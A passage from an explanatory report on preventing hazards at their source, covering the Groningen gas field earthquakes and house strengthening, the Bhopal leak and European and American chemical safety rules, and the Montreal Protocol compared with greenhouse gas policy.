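From 2014 the government set yearly limits, which NS Energy's *Groningen gas field* lists as 42.5 billion cubic metres for 2014, 39.4 for 2015, 27 for 2016 and 24 after that. The first limit was higher than the 40 billion Kamp had proposed, because the finance minister wanted the revenue. Several later cuts followed pressure from outside the ministry. Local authorities and residents' groups appealed against the extraction plans, and in 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, set a lower limit than the minister had. In 2017 another court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable, after which Shell and ExxonMobil wanted the state to take responsibility for production levels.

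After a magnitude 3.4 earthquake at Zeerijp in January 2018, the cabinet decided to end extraction by 2030. It brought the date forward after another earthquake of the same magnitude in 2019. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made the remaining gas much more valuable. Today in the Markets' *Dutch gasfield that caused earthquakes earned oil majors billions* (2023) puts the recoverable amount at about 450 billion cubic metres, almost three times what the EU had been importing from Russia a year. The government nevertheless kept to a final limit of 2.8 billion cubic metres. Regular production ended on 1 October 2023, and a law closed the field permanently on 19 April 2024.

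The table shows production alongside the earthquakes. The recent counts come from Ssessments' *Number of gas-related earthquakes dropped to 58 in 2022*, menterwolde.info's *Minder aardbevingen in Nederland*, Gore-Langton's *Earthquake of 2.8 shakes northern Groningen* (2026), and SodM. The limit for 2021–22 comes from NLOG's *Groningen gasfield*, a Dutch government page.

| Year | Gas from the field, billion cubic metres | Earthquakes |
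|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 88 extracted, the peak | Three light tremors felt by residents |
| 2012 | About 50 extracted | Magnitude 3.6 at Huizinge |
| 2013 | 54 extracted | No comparable count |
| 2018 | 20 extracted | 15, probably counting only magnitude 1.5 or more; strongest 3.4 |
| 2021–22 | 4.6 permitted | 75 nationwide in 2021 and 58 in 2022, all sizes |
| 2024 | None | 36 in the field, 6 of them of magnitude 1.5 or more; strongest 2.2 |
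| 2025 | None | 31 near the field, 7 of them of magnitude 1.5 or more; strongest 3.4 |

Comparing an early forecast with the actual number of earthquakes gives a rough idea of what the production cuts achieved. In *An outlook on event rates of induced earth quakes in the Netherlands*, van Putten and van Putten (2013) found that the number of earthquakes had doubled every 6.2 years since 2001 and projected one a day by 2025. In 2025 there were only 31 near the field, even though KNMI's larger network now detects tremors it would once have missed. Exponential growth might have slowed anyway, so not all of the difference can be attributed to the cuts. But a regression on data up to 2020, summarised in *Exploring seismic hazard in the Groningen gas field using adaptive kernel smoothing* (2022), also linked lower production to fewer earthquakes.

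### Why the ground still moves

Stopping gas extraction does not restore the pressure lost over sixty years of production, and it leaves pressure differences within the field. In 2014 the cabinet cut production by 80 per cent around Loppersum, then the most active area, so the pressure there stayed relatively high. Gas now flows from that area to emptier parts of the field, so the pressure in the north is still falling, and the faults there are still slipping. SodM expects earthquakes to continue until the pressure is equal across the field, but does not know how quickly they will end after that.

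The ground also responded late to the cuts. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of earthquakes was near the top of the range that models had predicted. The economics ministry told parliament that the probable explanation was a delay between pressure changes and earthquakes (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). The counts have matched the predictions since 2023, so SodM considers the delay small and short-lived. The slow levelling of pressure across the field matters more than this delay.

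On 14 November 2025, two years after the last regular production, a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck Zeerijp again. Modellers had estimated a 5 per cent chance of an earthquake of about that size in 2025. A magnitude 2.8 tremor, which KNMI classed as induced, followed near Zandeweer in August 2026. Gore-Langton notes that companies may continue extracting gas from smaller fields in the province until the end of 2032.

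### Strengthening houses and paying for damage

The programme to strengthen buildings began in 2013, when the main alternative was to cut production immediately. It aims to keep each person's chance of dying in a building damaged by an earthquake below 1 in 100,000 a year. A strong earthquake may still ruin a strengthened house, but the house should stand long enough for people to get out. Most of the more than 150,000 buildings in the area already meet the standard.

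NAM and the ministry planned to strengthen 3,000 houses in 2015 and 5,000 in 2016. In the first years, though, workers mostly replaced chimneys and other loose parts, and structural work started on a larger scale only in 2016. SodM's figures for 9 February 2026 show how far the National Coordinator for Groningen, the government body now in charge, had got:

| Addresses in the programme | 27,826 |
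|---|---|
| Found safe without building work | 11,446 |
| Strengthened or rebuilt | 7,318 |
| Still to strengthen, at least | 8,236 |
| Still to assess | 515 |
| Closed for other reasons | 311 |

The National Coordinator Groningen strengthened 1,436 addresses in 2025. At that pace, the remaining 8,236 would take until late 2031. The government had aimed to finish by 2028 but dropped that target in 2024. In June 2026 the coordinator still expected to finish by 2032, according to OOG Groningen's *NCG* (2026). Drimble's *Versterking Groningse woningen loopt dit jaar weer achter op de planning* (2026) reports that in October the coordinator said it would miss its target of 1,750 addresses for the year.

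The decision to close the field was one cause of the delay. Eric Wiebes, the minister in 2018, hoped that less shaking would cut the programme to 3,000 houses and used the expected savings to win over his colleagues. Officials partly halted the work while engineers recalculated the risk, and builders took other jobs. By the middle of 2019, 26,000 homes were waiting for inspection. The government also issued five building standards in six years because NAM insisted that each improvement in the risk estimates be taken into account. Some houses had to be assessed again.

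Officials have since tried keeping the expected shaking fixed instead. An advisory board recommended that engineers keep using the shaking expected for 2021 to 2023 until the programme ends, partly so that neighbours would be treated equally. This gives residents some certainty, but it may mean strengthening houses against more shaking than they now face. SodM has suggested that engineers could recalculate for buildings they assess from late 2026 on.

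Residents had filed more than 267,000 damage claims by the end of 2022, 85,000 of them for repeated damage. For decades they had to prove that an earthquake had caused a crack, which is difficult in old houses on soft soil. At the end of 2016 parliament reversed the burden of proof. The public institute that now handles claims settled 58,831 claims in 2025, and three-quarters of those applicants took a fixed payment of up to €10,000, which requires no investigation of the cause.

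Since 2016, researchers at the University of Groningen have linked repeated damage, long waits and complicated procedures to poorer health. In a 2025 study, school pupils whose homes had been damaged reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts, and the consequences of the damage mattered more than experiencing an earthquake. Surveys like these cannot fully separate the effects of the procedures from those of the earthquakes, but they suggest that a slow programme to reduce vulnerability can cause harm that counting safe buildings would miss. Residents whose homes are finished report more trust and a more positive view of the future.

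### Who gained and who carried the risk

The field brought the state about €363 billion over sixty years, which helped pay for the Dutch welfare state, and its gas heated homes throughout the country. The people living above it received little extra in return. By one estimate, only 1 per cent of a national investment fund financed by gas revenue had gone to the northern provinces by 2006. After the inquiry, the cabinet set aside €13 billion for repairs and for what the committee had called a debt of honour to the region, according to the encyclopedia article *Parliamentary inquiry into natural gas extraction Groningen*. That is less than 4 per cent of the revenue, although it excludes earlier spending.

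The Netherlands' decision to extract the gas in 1963 was defensible, because the benefits were very large and for the first decades nobody knew that extraction would cause earthquakes. The government is more open to criticism for its actions in 2013, when it knew about the danger and had a way to reduce production substantially.

The state was unlikely to restrain extraction because it had a 40 per cent interest in the field, as the Center on Global Energy Policy notes, and its economics ministry was responsible for the revenue, the gas supply and the residents' safety. Ending extraction became easier once it cost the state less. By 2017 the state's yearly gas revenue had fallen to €3.2 billion, partly because of the limits already in force, while the expected cost of strengthening houses was growing.

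Disputes over the cost of compensation have continued since gas extraction ended. NAM sometimes spent more on fighting a claim than it was worth. In June 2026 a court ruled that NAM does not currently have to contribute to the state's compensation for the lost value of unsold homes, according to NL Times' *Court orders new decision on compensation from oil company* (2026). The committee feared that claims would become harder to pursue once Shell and ExxonMobil dismantle NAM.

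### A limit agreed in advance

In 2006, a company in Basel, Switzerland, faced a similar choice while pumping water into hot granite about five kilometres under the city to develop a geothermal plant. Injected water raises the pressure inside faults, so they slip more easily. The company had agreed beforehand to a "traffic light" scheme for deciding when to slow down or stop, and it stopped pumping within days, on 8 December, after the tremors grew too strong. A magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck hours later, and three more above magnitude 3 followed within two months. The authorities abandoned the project in 2009.

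Because earthquakes can continue after pumping stops, a seismic threshold must be well below the magnitude people want to avoid. In Groningen, a limit of magnitude 3 would have halted extraction in 2003, nine years before the Huizinge earthquake. But stopping extraction there was harder than stopping the Basel plant, because most of the Netherlands depended on Groningen's gas, while no city relied on Basel for heat. Former heads of SodM told the inquiry that at a smaller field they would have stopped extraction immediately after earthquakes of that strength.

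A credible threshold for Groningen would therefore have required a replacement gas supply. In 2016 the government postponed a €500 million plant for adding nitrogen to other gas so that Dutch appliances could burn it. The oil companies had lobbied against the plant, fearing that it would leave Groningen gas unsold. In 2018, according to Natural Gas World, the minister was counting on a new nitrogen plant, operating from 2022, to help close the field.

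## Chemical plant accidents from Bhopal to the Seveso rules

The earthquakes in Groningen did their damage over decades, whereas gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, a city of about a million people in central India, killed thousands on the night of 2–3 December 1984. Chemical accidents can be that deadly, but the harm stays local and an identifiable company owns the factory. Governments have responded by regulating both the factories and the land around them.

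### The leak at Bhopal

The Bhopal factory belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide and made an insecticide called Sevin. One ingredient was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts violently with water. According to Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005), the authorities first approved the site only for mixing pesticides from ready-made ingredients, but competition led the company to start making MIC there. By 1984 demand had fallen, the factory was running at a quarter of capacity, and managers were preparing to close it.

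On the evening of 2 December, about 500 litres of water got into a tank holding 42 tonnes of MIC, according to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while Broughton thinks a faulty valve let in water that workers were using to clean pipes. The water reacted with the MIC and gave off heat, which sped up the reaction, and at around 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way. About 40 tonnes escaped over 90 minutes, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, and the vapour, which is heavier than air, spread along the ground.

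The factory had safety equipment for this situation. Union Carbide listed it at a press conference in 1985, and Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* reproduces the list. Broughton and a 1985 timeline in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a chemical engineering journal, describe the equipment's condition that night.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0°C, where it reacts slowly | Off since June; the tank was at about 15–20°C |
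| Temperature alarm | Warn operators at 11°C | Disconnected |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October; needed a manual start |
| Flare tower | Burn gas that got through the scrubber | Out of service for three months |

*The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes a money-losing plant where managers had cut staff, training and maintenance, and those cuts could disable all four safeguards at once. If the safeguards had instead failed independently, each on one day in ten, all four would have been out of action together on only one day in 10,000.

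Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The official count was 2,153, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database*, and some unofficial estimates exceed 16,000. Broughton gives 3,800 immediate deaths, cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days, and adds 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Records were also poor. Nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town beside the factory, and many survivors left the city before researchers could follow their health.

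In the risk formula, the hazard was the MIC together with the neglected equipment that should have contained it. Exposure came from the plant's location. The city had zoned the site for light industry and commerce, and most of the immediate victims lived in the slum next to it. They were vulnerable because they were asleep, much of the housing was poor, the hospitals lacked doctors and beds, and the city had no system for handling mass casualties. Doctors also did not know exactly which gas they were dealing with.

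Addressing any of the three factors would have saved lives. But better hospitals could only have treated people who had already breathed the gas, and a buffer zone would have required the city to keep settlers off the land for as long as the factory operated. Storing less MIC would have reduced the danger whatever the city did.

### Inherently safer design

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, had argued for smaller stocks several years before Bhopal, with the slogan "what you don't have, can't leak". In 1974 a large quantity of hot cyclohexane leaked and exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killing 28 people. Kletz thought that engineers were adding more and more protective equipment to processes that could have been less dangerous to begin with.

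Engineers call this inherently safer design. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists the usual four ways of achieving it:

- Use less of the dangerous substance, for example by consuming MIC as soon as it forms instead of storing it.
- Substitute a less hazardous substance.
- Moderate the conditions, for example by diluting a chemical or working at lower pressure.
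- Simplify the process, so that operators have fewer chances to make a mistake.

Kletz pointed out that the MIC at Bhopal was an intermediate, not a raw material or a product, and that storing it was convenient but not essential. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical companies would not keep it in big tanks. Manufacturers can also make Sevin without MIC by combining the same raw materials in a different order, although both routes need phosgene, another very toxic gas.

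Kletz's approach agrees with the hierarchy of controls, a ranking that safety specialists apply in all kinds of workplaces. They first try to eliminate a hazard, then to replace it with a lesser one, then to separate people from it with equipment, then to change how people work, and last to protect them with masks and gloves. For chemical plants, the EPA prefers inherently safer design, followed by passive measures such as blast walls, active ones such as alarms, and finally procedures such as checklists. The lower a measure ranks, the more has to go right during the accident. A blast wall needs no electricity, but an alarm needs power, maintenance and somebody to respond. All four Bhopal safeguards in the table were active measures.

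Critics reply that safer design can move a hazard elsewhere. A factory that stores less may need more deliveries, which shifts some risk to roads and railways. The best-documented example comes from Bhopal's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, which Bayer later owned. In August 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris at the shield around a tank containing 6.8 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC). A year later Bayer announced that it would cut its MIC storage by 80 per cent, and Congress paid for a study of the alternatives, the National Academy of Sciences' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience*.

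The committee found that no alternative was best in every respect. Making the pesticide aldicarb without MIC could have produced a less pure product and exposed workers to more hazardous dust. Making MIC only as needed would have eliminated the risk of a catastrophic release into the community, but it required a major redesign. The process the owners chose put the neighbours at greater risk but produced less wastewater.

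These drawbacks are small compared with another Bhopal, so the comparison depends on how likely a large release was. An independent expert appointed by a court in 2011 considered the risk very low. Bayer gave up MIC that March for commercial reasons. Residents had sued to stop it from restarting production, and the delay meant the company would miss the growing season.

### What the Seveso rules require

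The European rules take their name from Seveso, an Italian town near a chemical plant that released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. The first directive followed in 1982. The current one, Seveso III, dates from 2012 and covers roughly 12,000 sites.

A site's duties depend on how much of each dangerous substance it holds. For chlorine, the lower tier begins at 10 tonnes and the upper tier, with stricter duties, at 25 tonnes. For methyl isocyanate (MIC), 0.15 tonnes is enough for the upper tier, and the Bhopal tank held 280 times that amount. Companies also have a reason to keep smaller stocks, since a site that stays below the thresholds avoids the duties.

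| What Seveso III requires | Which factor it acts on |
|---|---|
| Operators tell the authorities what they hold and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents | Hazard |
| Upper-tier operators submit a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and shows that they have taken the necessary measures | Hazard |
| Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years | Hazard |
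| Authorities prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient | Hazard |
| Planners keep suitable distances between dangerous sites and homes or public places | Exposure |
| Upper-tier operators and local authorities prepare emergency plans and test them at least every three years | Vulnerability |
| Neighbours receive information on what to do in an accident | Vulnerability |

European governments added land-use planning to the Seveso rules in 1996, partly because of Bhopal, but planners find it much easier to refuse new houses than to remove old ones. In 2001 an ammonium nitrate explosion at a factory in Toulouse killed 31 people. The city had grown around the factory. Operators have to show that the risks of the process they use are under control, but they don't have to choose the safest process available.

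Disaster policy in this field also includes prevention at the source. The UNDRR guide to man-made and technological hazards covers preventing industrial, nuclear and transport accidents as well as preparing the people nearby. UNDRR can only advise. National regulators have the authority to close a factory, and in Europe the Seveso rules oblige them to use it.

### What European accident data can prove

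EU countries have reported roughly 30 major accidents a year to the European Commission's eMARS database, or about one for every 400 sites. This rate is low for an industry that handles such dangerous materials, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the rules prevented. Europe has no comparable sites that operated without the rules, and better technology or pressure from insurers may also have prevented some accidents. Countries may also differ in how thoroughly they report.

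The data are least informative about the worst accidents, because these are rare. If Europe averaged one accident on the scale of Bhopal every fifty years, it would still have a 45 per cent chance of going forty years without one. A long period without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the Seveso rules work.

### The American dispute over safer technology

Successive administrations in the United States have disagreed over whether regulators should make companies consider safer technology. The EPA asked for comments on the idea in 1995 but did not adopt it. In 2017 it ordered refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to assess safer alternatives, and in 2019 it withdrew the order.

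A 2024 rule restored the duty for refineries and chemical plants. At 662 facilities the agency considered riskier, operators also had to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable and to adopt at least one passive measure or an equally protective combination of other measures. They had until May 2027 to start complying. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that every new version of the rules has led to lawsuits, most of which are now dormant.

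In March 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced that the agency would reconsider the 2024 rule, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Its February 2026 proposal would remove the safer-technology duties for existing plants and require only an initial assessment for new processes. The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's trade association, welcomed the proposal. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). In late September, the environmental law group Earthjustice, which published *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, was still campaigning against the proposal.

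The EPA's main argument is about cost. It estimates that the duties would cost the 662 facilities $208.9 million a year, while accidents at such facilities cost an average of $277.6 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The duties would have to prevent 75 per cent of those losses to pay for themselves, and the agency knows of no data suggesting that they would.

But an average over ten years without a catastrophe counts the cost of catastrophes as zero. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 500 chance of a release that kills 3,800 people. At $10 million per life, roughly what American agencies assume, this adds $76 million to the expected yearly loss, and the measures would then have to prevent 59 per cent of the total. That is still a large share, so the case for the 2024 rule requires either a higher chance of catastrophe or measures that are especially good at preventing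 one.

The same difficulty affects the EPA's treatment of hydrogen fluoride, which some refineries use to make petrol and which can kill at 30 parts per million. The agency accepts that other refineries have successfully used safer alternatives, but it cites costs of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a single unit. It adds that several other chemicals cause more accidents per facility. That comparison is relevant to ordinary accidents, but it is little help in judging how many people the worst release could kill.

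The two sides also rely on different accident counts. The EPA reports that accidents at the facilities it regulates fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, while the number of facilities fell by only 7 per cent. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases causing injury or death rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. Both reports could be true if the counts cover different sites, or if accidents have become fewer but more harmful.

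Evidence from individual states has not settled whether safer-technology rules reduce accidents. In 2019 the EPA found that places with similar rules had no lower accident rates than the country as a whole. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, zero to two a year, to support a conclusion. The later judgement is sounder, because with so few accidents even a halving of the risk could go unnoticed for many years.

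The EPA has a good reason to favour new processes, because changing a design costs much less before the plant is built. But exempting existing plants leaves their hazards in place until the owners choose to replace the plants.

### Why accidents have been good teachers

Much of chemical safety policy responds to particular accidents. The Seveso accident led to the first European directive, and the EU tightened its rules on ammonium nitrate after the Toulouse accident. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* recounts that India passed its Environment Protection Act in 1986 and issued rules on emergency planning for chemical accidents in 1996.

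Chemical plants are well suited to learning from accidents. Many use similar equipment, so a fault that investigators find in one can be corrected in others. Small accidents and near misses are common enough to reveal weaknesses before a large accident does. The harm is limited in area, so investigators, courts and regulators can still function afterwards. Chemicals do not adapt to safety measures, so a remedy that works once will usually keep working if operators maintain it.

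Even so, the lessons of Bhopal spread slowly. MIC was still in the tank at Institute 24 years later. Companies also need a reason to act on such lessons, and Bhopal gave them a weak one. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, and families of the dead received an average of $2,200. Broughton notes that the company's share price rose 7 per cent when it announced the settlement.

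## Ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases

Moving people away from a chemical plant can protect them from its gas, but not from gases that last long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere. Governments have tried to stop two such hazards at the source. They have phased out almost all ozone-depleting chemicals, but greenhouse gas emissions remain at about their highest level ever.

### How refrigerants destroy ozone

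Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, is concentrated roughly 15 to 35 km above the ground, in the stratosphere, where it absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) radiation. Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they do not burn and react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. UV radiation breaks up the CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom, which destroys ozone in two steps:

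Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying an ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy thousands. Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind traps frigid air there, and that cloud particles formed in this air help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

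### Phase-outs, trade bans and a fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. But governments met regularly to review the science, and they could tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that bound every member. Within five years they had agreed to phase out these CFCs completely.

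| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Zero from 1994 | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs, a weaker substitute for CFCs | Nearly zero from 2020 | Nearly zero from 2030 |
| HFCs, a later substitute, added in 2016 | Down 85 per cent by 2036 | Down 80 to 85 per cent by the mid-2040s |

Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and a company could gain little by moving its factory there. Since 1991 a fund has paid developing countries more than $4 billion to cover the extra cost of converting their factories. Every country eventually joined the treaty.

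Countries have phased out almost 99 per cent of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. The 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

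Recovery may come later than those dates. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are holding back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the exempted chemicals and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

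The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering, because weather affects it so much. According to figures in WMO (2026), the greatest loss of ozone in 2025 was 27 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 9.6 million square miles at the peak of the season, and NOAA quotes an estimate that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

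Enforcement has worked against at least one violation. In 2018 an American-led team reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected, which implied new production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. Tracing the gas depended on instruments that happened to be downwind. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

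### Why sunscreen could not replace the treaty

Newspapers reported in 1987 that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, to a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Critics ridiculed him, but the proposal is worth assessing as an example of reducing vulnerability instead of controlling the source.

In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of the chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 in the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone had gone and the sunburning radiation in northern summers had more than doubled. A sunscreen with protection factor 30 lets through a thirtieth of the burning radiation in laboratory tests, so in principle even a thin, careless layer would more than offset a doubling on the skin it covered. But billions of people, including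 those who could not afford sunscreen, would have had to apply it every day for life.

Ozone loss exposes crops to more ultraviolet (UV) radiation, and farmers cannot shield whole fields from it. The UN Environment Programme lists crop damage alongside skin cancer and cataracts among the risks of ozone loss, and plankton at the base of the ocean's food chain are also sensitive to UV. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. A team led by Paul Young estimated in 2021 that without the Montreal Protocol the world would be about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, partly because damaged plants would absorb less carbon dioxide. Such results assume that nobody would have restricted CFCs for decades, even as crops failed. Governments would probably have acted at some point, so the simulations overstate how much harm the treaty prevented, though not how much the chemicals could have done.

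Hats and sunscreen remain useful in the meantime, since old CFCs will stay in the air for decades.

### Emissions and warming today

Greenhouse gas emissions are under much weaker control. According to UNEP's latest *Emissions Gap Report*, published in October and summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), growth in emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016. In 2025 the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly less than in 2024. But the dip came from forests and land use, where emissions vary from year to year, and emissions from fossil fuels still rose.

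Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries fully delivered their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The world was heading for around 4°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2015, according to Dawn. Prevention at the source has therefore had some effect, although part of the improvement comes from changes in how UNEP calculates the projections.

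The Paris Agreement aimed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

| | Cut needed for the best remaining scenario | Cut if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, compared with 2025 | 18 per cent | 5–8 per cent |
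| By 2035, compared with 2025 | 45 per cent | 11–15 per cent |

### Why greenhouse gases are harder to control

A few dozen companies made the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and DuPont made about a quarter of them. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from fossil fuels, which supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and from farms, cement works and cleared forests. In the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Anne Olhoff, chief scientific editor of UNEP's 2025 report, called changing how the world economy works "a monstrous task", according to Health Policy Watch.

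The incentives differ as well. In 1988 the EPA estimated that carrying out the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the estimated benefits to the United States would have been $1.4 trillion, about 65 times the cost. The value the agency put on future lives is open to dispute, but only a very large error in that value would have changed the decision.

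A country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions pays for the cuts itself but shares the benefit with every other country. Suppose a country that suffers 2 per cent of the world's climate damage spends $100 on a cut that prevents $300 of damage worldwide. The world as a whole gains $200, but the country avoids only $6 of damage and so loses $94. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to act.

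The Paris Agreement does little to change that calculation. Countries choose their own targets, and nobody penalises them for missing one or for leaving, as the United States did in January 2026. UNEP warned that the withdrawal and new American policies would add to warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Compliance can also mean little, because countries on track for their targets have typically set ones weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway, as climate scientist Rogelj (2026) points out.

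Regulation was partly responsible for the cheap substitutes that are often given as the main reason for the success on ozone. DuPont scaled back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it once they seemed likely. Something similar is happening in energy, where solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. UNEP's *New report highlights five reasons for hope in the climate fight* (2026) finds that several clean technologies may be close to becoming mainstream, though this is not guaranteed. Steel, cement and long-distance flight still lack substitutes at a comparable price.

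HFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali brought them under the Montreal Protocol, including its trade rules and fund. WMO counts 164 parties to the Kigali Amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. HFCs cause the same harm as carbon dioxide, but they come from a limited number of factories and their users can switch at moderate cost. Governments seem able to agree on binding rules when those conditions hold. A climate treaty copied from the Montreal Protocol would still have met resistance from everyone who depends on cheap fossil energy.

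### Cutting emissions and adapting to the impacts

In climate policy, unlike in disaster policy, "mitigation" means reducing a hazard at its source. "Adaptation" means reducing exposure and vulnerability. Because the Sendai Framework leaves mitigation in this sense to the climate convention, disaster agencies work mostly on adaptation. Climate negotiators have added a third category, "loss and damage", for harm that neither prevents.

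Cutting emissions lowers every climate risk everywhere, but slowly, and a country that acts alone sees little benefit. Adaptation can protect a particular place within years, and it usually benefits the people who pay for it. A cyclone in Bangladesh killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, while one of comparable strength in 2007 killed fewer than 5,000 by the official count. Mangrove forests absorbed part of the 2007 storm, but warnings, embankments and shelters explain much of the difference.

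The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, distinguishes soft limits to adaptation, where a remedy exists but people cannot get it, often for lack of money, from hard limits, where there is no remedy. Coral reefs are at or near a hard limit. According to Dawn, 1.5°C of warming would destroy at least 70 per cent of them and 2°C would destroy 99 per cent. Since even UNEP's best scenario exceeds 1.7°C, most reefs will probably be lost whatever people do locally.

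Low-lying islands face both kinds of limit. A further 5 to 10 cm of sea-level rise by 2050 should double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific, according to the UNEP report on overshoot covered by Health Policy Watch, and salt is getting into drinking water. Islands with enough money can build sea walls and desalination plants, but many atolls are made of porous coral rock, so water comes up through the ground behind a wall.

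Most poor countries will reach the soft limit first. They will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, according to UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report*, which Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) summarises. Rich countries provided $28.2–31.7 billion in 2024, and international public finance for adaptation had grown by only $1 billion in a year (allAfrica, 2026). At that pace it would be around $41 billion in 2035. Governments have agreed to aim for three times the current amount, which would cover at most 29 per cent of the need. Developing countries also spend their own money, and Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026) reports that finance among them rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

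### Does protection weaken the will to prevent?

For years many environmentalists avoided talking about adaptation. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that relying on it was a kind of laziness, but he later changed his mind. The worry is that people who feel protected will see less reason to cut emissions.

Some findings support it. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber surveyed farmers in Illinois and found that those concerned about climate change tended to change how they grew crops, change how they sold them, or support government action, but seldom did more than one of these. In a 2017 experiment by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, Americans who were told about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which slightly lowered their support for cutting emissions. Carbon removal may reassure people more than adaptation does, though, because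 it promises to undo the problem.

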